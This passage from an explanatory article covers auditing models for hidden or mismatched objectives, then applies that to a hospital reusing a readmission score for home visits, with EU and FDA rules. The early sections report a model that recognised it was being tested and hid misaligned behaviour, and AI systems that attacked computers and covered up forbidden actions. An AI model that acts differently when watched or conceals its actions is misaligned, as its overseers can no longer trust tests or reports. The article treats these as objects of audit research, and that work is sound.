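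The result shows that access matters, but the comparison between teams doesn't show which kind. Each successful team had both the weights and the data, and the data contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. An ordinary training set is unlikely to contain anything so revealing. Only one team lacked access, so differences in skill could also have affected the result.

A later method from Anthropic makes less use of such clues. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into sentences. They use two language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

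activation → description → reconstructed activation

Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude, the company's chat model, is completing a couplet. The descriptions show that it has planned to end the line with "rabbit" before it reaches that word.

In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it. They could succeed even without the training data, so information from inside a model can be enough for such an investigation in at least some cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and they confirmed these findings with other methods.

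Confirmation is important because the tool has a mismatched objective of its own. It is trained for accurate reconstruction, but its users want a true and readable account of what the model is computing. The training target doesn't directly reward truth or readability, so two models could in principle converge on wording that helps reconstruction but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly encourage faithful explanations, but in their tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

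Some audits need no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons in a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) with the same neurons in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models. Neurons were also better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who already knows what to look for may therefore do better with an ordinary classifier.

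### Asking the model about itself

A chat model's own account of what its training changed is easy to obtain, but it is a product of the same training. If people prefer reassuring responses, a reward model will score reassuring accounts highly, whether or not they are accurate. Even without that pressure, a model may lack access to the relevant facts. An experiment by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed. Models could sometimes name the concept, but the ability was inconsistent and depended on the context.

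Researchers have tried to improve on this by training models to report accurately. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a fine-tuned model so that it answers questions such as "How did your behavior change after fine-tuning?" Researchers trained early versions on models in which they had planted a behavior, so they knew the correct answer. But *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers usually need to know about unintended side effects. For example, training a customer-support model on ordinary conversations may make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

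They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety, and gave each one up to 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories. Another language model rated the responses from 1 to 5 for how far they complied with harmful requests. The change in each category is:

shift = average rating of the fine-tuned model − average rating of the original model

Suppose the original model averages 1.4 on requests about cyberattacks and the fine-tuned model averages 2.3 (invented numbers). The shift is +0.9, and the adapter should learn to report that the model has become riskier in this category. The researchers also designed a new type of adapter that processes the original model's activity separately from the changes from fine-tuning.

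Adapters trained in this way could also report shifts in models and categories not seen in training, and the new type generally did better than the old. Yoshida and colleagues suggest using such reports as a quick first check before full testing. This use seems right, because the correct answers in training came from safety tests. The adapter has learned to describe what those tests would find, so its reports are not evidence that the tests cover everything that matters. The reports also describe changes in behaviour rather than their causes, and a model can become more compliant for several reasons.

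### Planted objectives and natural ones

Researchers usually plant the objectives in auditing experiments because they need to know the right answer. Chen and colleagues point out that such audits typically look for a single, known objective, whereas developers often cannot anticipate what training will produce. A planted objective may also be easier to find, because someone chose it, could describe it in a sentence, and trained the model on data that repeatedly illustrated it. An objective that arises naturally may be a slight tendency spread over many kinds of conversation, such as the small weight on permissiveness in the Obj-Disco study.

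Some evidence suggests that tools can find problems nobody planted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. So the perfect score partly reflected the model's awareness of the test. The rate in real use may not be 8%, because altering a model's activity can affect its behaviour in other ways.

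Audits can succeed without looking inside a model. People noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy by talking to it, and Movva and colleagues found the votes against refusals in the preference data. They also note that another team had found many unsafe choices in LMArena by prompting language models and grouping their answers. Internal tools are worth the effort only if they find things these simpler methods miss, such as a model's unstated belief that it is being tested.

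Such cases may become more common. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's newest models are much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may catch fewer problems. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of one of its recent models is harder to monitor. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

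For these reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor models that the public uses. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

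## What should an operator do before reusing a model?

An operator who wants to use a model for a new purpose can check for a mismatch in six steps, starting with the one that takes the least work. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but each step guards against a failure that has occurred in practice or in an experiment.

| Step | Reason | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the training target exactly as the data recorded it | A name such as "risk score" can hide the label | The description contains a word, such as "need", that matches nothing in the data |
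| 2. Write down the deployment goal as an outcome someone could measure | A vague goal seems to fit any model | Two colleagues look at the same past cases and disagree about which went well |
| 3. List what would have to be true for the target to serve the goal | The later steps need specific claims to test | Nobody can think of an observation that would prove an item wrong |
| 4. Ask a domain expert to predict what the model should rely on, then read an explanation of the whole model together | Most explanations look sensible to someone with no prior expectation | The expert saw the explanation first, or thought about the label instead of the goal |
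| 5. Measure the real outcome in a sample of cases | The test score concerns only the label | Many of the sampled cases have no result |
| 6. Run a trial if the model will change what people do | Past records don't show what new decisions will cause | Staff ignore the model |

### A readmission score and home visits

Suppose a hospital uses a score to forecast how many discharged patients will return, so it can keep enough beds free. It now wants to use the same score to decide which patients a nurse should visit at home.

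The hospital first has to find out what the score predicts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examines four widely used scores: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and one from the Johns Hopkins ACG system. All four predict readmission within 30 days, but HATRIX counts every readmission and the others only unplanned ones. LACE's developers also counted deaths. If the hospital's score uses only its own billing records, it predicts unplanned returns to this hospital within 30 days, and a patient who dies at home or goes to another hospital counts as a success.

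Next, the managers write down their goal. They might want to prevent serious deterioration in the 30 days after discharge, whether or not the patient returns. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends agreeing on the goal with the people involved before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, developers may adopt whichever recorded outcome they can predict accurately.

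For the score to serve this goal, at least three things would have to be true:

- Patients who deteriorate come back to the hospital. The checklist's researchers doubt this, because hospital use also depends on insurance, access, local resources and people's willingness to seek care.
- Visits help the patients with the highest scores most.
- Follow-up care is the same now as in the records. If the hospital has since started phoning patients after discharge, the score may overstate their risk.

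For the fourth step, the hospital asks a community nurse what would make a visit useful. She might list living alone, confusion about medicines and difficulty getting to a clinic. If the hospital uses LACE, she then learns that it awards points for length of stay, emergency admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. LACE includes none of her factors, perhaps because hospital records rarely contain them. For this reason, the checklist's researchers left out scores that require details such as living arrangements or frailty.

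The hospital might still choose patients well with LACE, since the sickest patients may also be the ones who struggle at home. But it can use the comparison to decide what to measure. The evidence for asking the nurse first is indirect. In the apartment-price experiments, showing people a model's weights did detectable harm unless they had first made their own estimates.

The hospital then phones a random sample of 400 patients 30 days after discharge and also checks death records. Suppose it gets these results:

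| Patients | Number in sample | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by score | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Everyone else | 360 | 54 (15%) |

If nurses can visit one patient in ten, they would reach 16 of the 70 who deteriorated by choosing on score, and about 7 by choosing at random. The score is useful for finding patients in trouble, though it misses most of them. The 40% deterioration rate among high scorers is based on only 40 patients and could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, so the hospital might sample more high scorers. It should also follow up patients who don't answer the phone, because they may have the worst access to care.

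Sometimes, as with undetected crime, nobody can measure the real outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* then suggests checking whether a conclusion holds for several proxies and under a range of assumptions about how they relate to that outcome. Agreement between proxies is weaker evidence if they share a bias. Arrests and missed court dates, for example, might both depend on how closely the authorities watch someone.

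Finally, the sample shows who deteriorates but not whom a visit would help. To find out, the hospital can choose patients at random from the whole range of scores, visit them and compare them with similar patients it did not visit. The results might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Score | Deteriorate without a visit | Deteriorate with a visit | Cases prevented per 100 visits |
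|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 7% | 1 |
| Middle | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| High | 40% | 37% | 3 |

Here the score ranks risk correctly, but the hospital would prevent more harm by visiting patients in the middle of the ranking. An American programme had a similar problem. It required unemployed people with the highest predicted risk of using up their benefits to attend employment and training services. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Black and colleagues (2003) found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Better predictions would therefore have done little to improve the choice of participants.

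A trial that assigns visits at random shows whom visits help, but not whether giving staff the score improves their decisions. To find that out, the hospital would have to give the score to only some teams and check whether those teams use it. In one large pilot, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

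### Three ways to formulate the problem

The results help the hospital decide what kind of model it needs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* distinguishes three formulations.

**Pure prediction** suits decisions like whether to take an umbrella, as long as the operator knows how good or bad each decision would be for each outcome. The model estimates the probability of each outcome y for a case with features x, and the operator chooses the decision d with the lowest expected loss:

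expected loss of d = Σ loss(d, y) × P(y | x)

The hospital's original use is close to this. Keeping beds free has little effect on how many patients fall ill, and managers know roughly what an empty bed or a shortage costs.

Prediction alone can also be enough when a remedy works very well for nearly everyone who would otherwise have a bad outcome. In Los Angeles, researchers predicted who was likely to become homeless so that an outreach programme could offer them cash. If the cash works well enough, differences in how much it helps each person hardly matter, and the main task is to find the people at risk.

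**Decision-aware learning** also requires the operator to know the loss from each decision, but it trains the model to reduce that loss instead of the prediction error. This is useful when predictions are imperfect and some errors matter more than others. Suppose a nurse can take either of two routes, which really take 30 and 34 minutes:

| | Route A | Route B | Route chosen | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
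| True time | 30 | 34 | | |
| Model 1 predicts | 33 | 32 | B | 4 minutes |
| Model 2 predicts | 20 | 40 | A | None |

Model 1's predictions are much closer to the true times, but they send the nurse the wrong way. Ordinary training would still favour Model 1, while decision-aware training would favour Model 2. Decision-aware training suits routing and supply problems, in which many predictions combine into one plan, but it does not help if nobody knows how the decision affects the outcome.

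**Individual treatment rules** are for actions whose effect varies from person to person, such as the financial aid reminders. The operator treats everyone whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. If the hospital can visit only one patient in ten, it sets the threshold so that a tenth of patients qualify.

Past records can give a wrong estimate of the effect, as they did for the software company's discounts. For example, if nurses had previously visited the patients who seemed most confused, those patients might have done worse than others even if the visits helped. A randomised trial avoids this problem but may need many patients.

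The invented results favour an individual treatment rule for home visits. The hospital might still decide that the sickest patients should come first, even if visits help them less. It should then rank patients by risk, preferably using a model trained on deterioration instead of readmission. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* says there can be good moral reasons for such a choice, but that organisations should argue for it openly instead of assuming it is efficient.

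### Choosing a remedy

If the label is the problem and a better one is available, retraining the model on it is usually the best remedy. The hospital could obtain records of deaths and of admissions to other hospitals, and count any of these events as a bad outcome. The new label would miss fewer patients than the old one, but it would still miss those who deteriorate at home without dying or seeking care.

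If the real outcome is available only for a small sample, developers can keep the old label and drop features that predict it without predicting the real outcome, as in the health-cost example. Past emergency visits are an obvious candidate for removal because they partly reflect access to care. But frequent visits can also indicate severe illness, so the hospital should use the sample to compare models with and without them.

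Editing a term, as with asthma in the pneumonia model, suits a readable model with a few identifiable faults. It cannot add information the model never had, such as whether a patient lives alone. None of these changes can show which patients a visit helps. If the hospital needs to know that, it has to estimate treatment effects.

A hospital that bought its score usually cannot retrain or edit it, so it can only restrict how the score is used or decline to use it. It could, for example, let the score add patients to the nurses' list but never remove anyone. This protects patients whom the score wrongly rates as low-risk only if there are enough visits for everyone on the list, because otherwise the added patients displace others.

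Declining to reuse a model makes sense when the checks find a serious mismatch that nobody can repair or contain. For instance, many American cities used a questionnaire called VI-SPDAT to rank homeless people for scarce housing. Evaluations later suggested that it understated some people's vulnerability and produced worse results for certain groups. Its developer, OrgCode, announced that it should be phased out.

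An operator who declines a model still has to choose people, so the fair comparison is with whatever would replace it, such as a waiting list or staff judgement, which may have worse biases. In very poorly funded programmes, more resources may do more good than better targeting. If the hospital can visit only a handful of patients, hiring another nurse could help more people than any change to the score.

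### What documents and the law require

Many developers publish a model card, a short document that describes a model. The format that Google researchers proposed in 2018 includes a section listing the model's intended uses and users, and the uses its developers consider out of scope. An operator can often find the training target in the card too. But model cards are generally voluntary, and developers can rule out only the uses they have thought of. People may also ignore the warnings, as the judge did with the one in Loomis's report.

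The European Union's AI Act gives a system's intended purpose legal force. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. *Article 3* (European Commission) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. Predicting a label accurately is therefore not enough to establish performance in the Act's sense.

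Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its overall presentation promotes high-risk uses, even if the provider's terms of service forbid them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Under *Article 25* (European Commission), a deployer that gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator should look for this statement early, because it may have to do the checks without the original provider's help.

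The home visits could fall under this rule. In *Essential Services*, the European Commission classifies as high-risk a system that local authorities use to prioritise limited hours of home care. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside that category, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. The hospital wants to use its score to prioritise patients, so it should get legal advice on whether its visits count as an essential public service.

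These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline in *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include access to public services, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

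In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software largely by the manufacturer's intended use, which the agency infers from labelling, advertising and other evidence. To market a cleared product for a substantially different use, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation. But the FDA does not usually control how doctors use a lawfully marketed device on their patients, so a hospital may be able to reuse a product without any new review.

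The FDA may never review some scores. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, administrative software that analyses past insurance claims to predict future use of care is not a medical device. This description seems to fit the algorithm that predicted health costs.

Neither legal system directly tests whether the training target matches the new goal. Article 25 applies when a new purpose makes a system high-risk, so an airline that used a failure predictor to design engines might have no new duties, even if the model was a poor guide to design. Operators should therefore check for a mismatch even when the law does not require it.

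### When a lighter check is enough

The full procedure is not always worthwhile. An operator can make a rough decision by multiplying the chance of a mismatch by the harm it would do. In the invented trial, 2,400 visits a year to high scorers would prevent 72 cases of deterioration, while the same number of visits to patients in the middle would prevent 192, a difference of 120. If the hospital thought the chance of this mismatch was one in five, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 120, or 24 cases a year, which would justify a fairly expensive trial. With only 20 visits a year, the expected loss would be 0.2 cases, and a trial that small could not detect the difference.

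The first three steps take a few hours and are almost always worth doing. The later ones matter less when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and the operator soon learns the real outcome for every case. The bed forecast meets these conditions reasonably well. Managers can compare it with the number of patients who return each month and correct it if it drifts.

A trial may also cost less than it seems. If the hospital has too few nurses to visit every eligible patient, it has to leave some out anyway. Choosing whom to visit by lottery for a few months creates a comparison group, and the main extra cost is following up the patients who were not visited.

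An operator can also save money by trying a simpler rule first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research on Wisconsin schools in which information about schools and districts worked as well as individual risk scores for targeting dropout prevention. A simple rule can have a mismatched objective too, but it is easier to check.

A light check is risky when the people harmed by a mistake are unlikely to appear in the operator's data. If a patient got no visit, deteriorated and never returned, the hospital's records would contain no sign of a mistake, and the programme would seem to be working.
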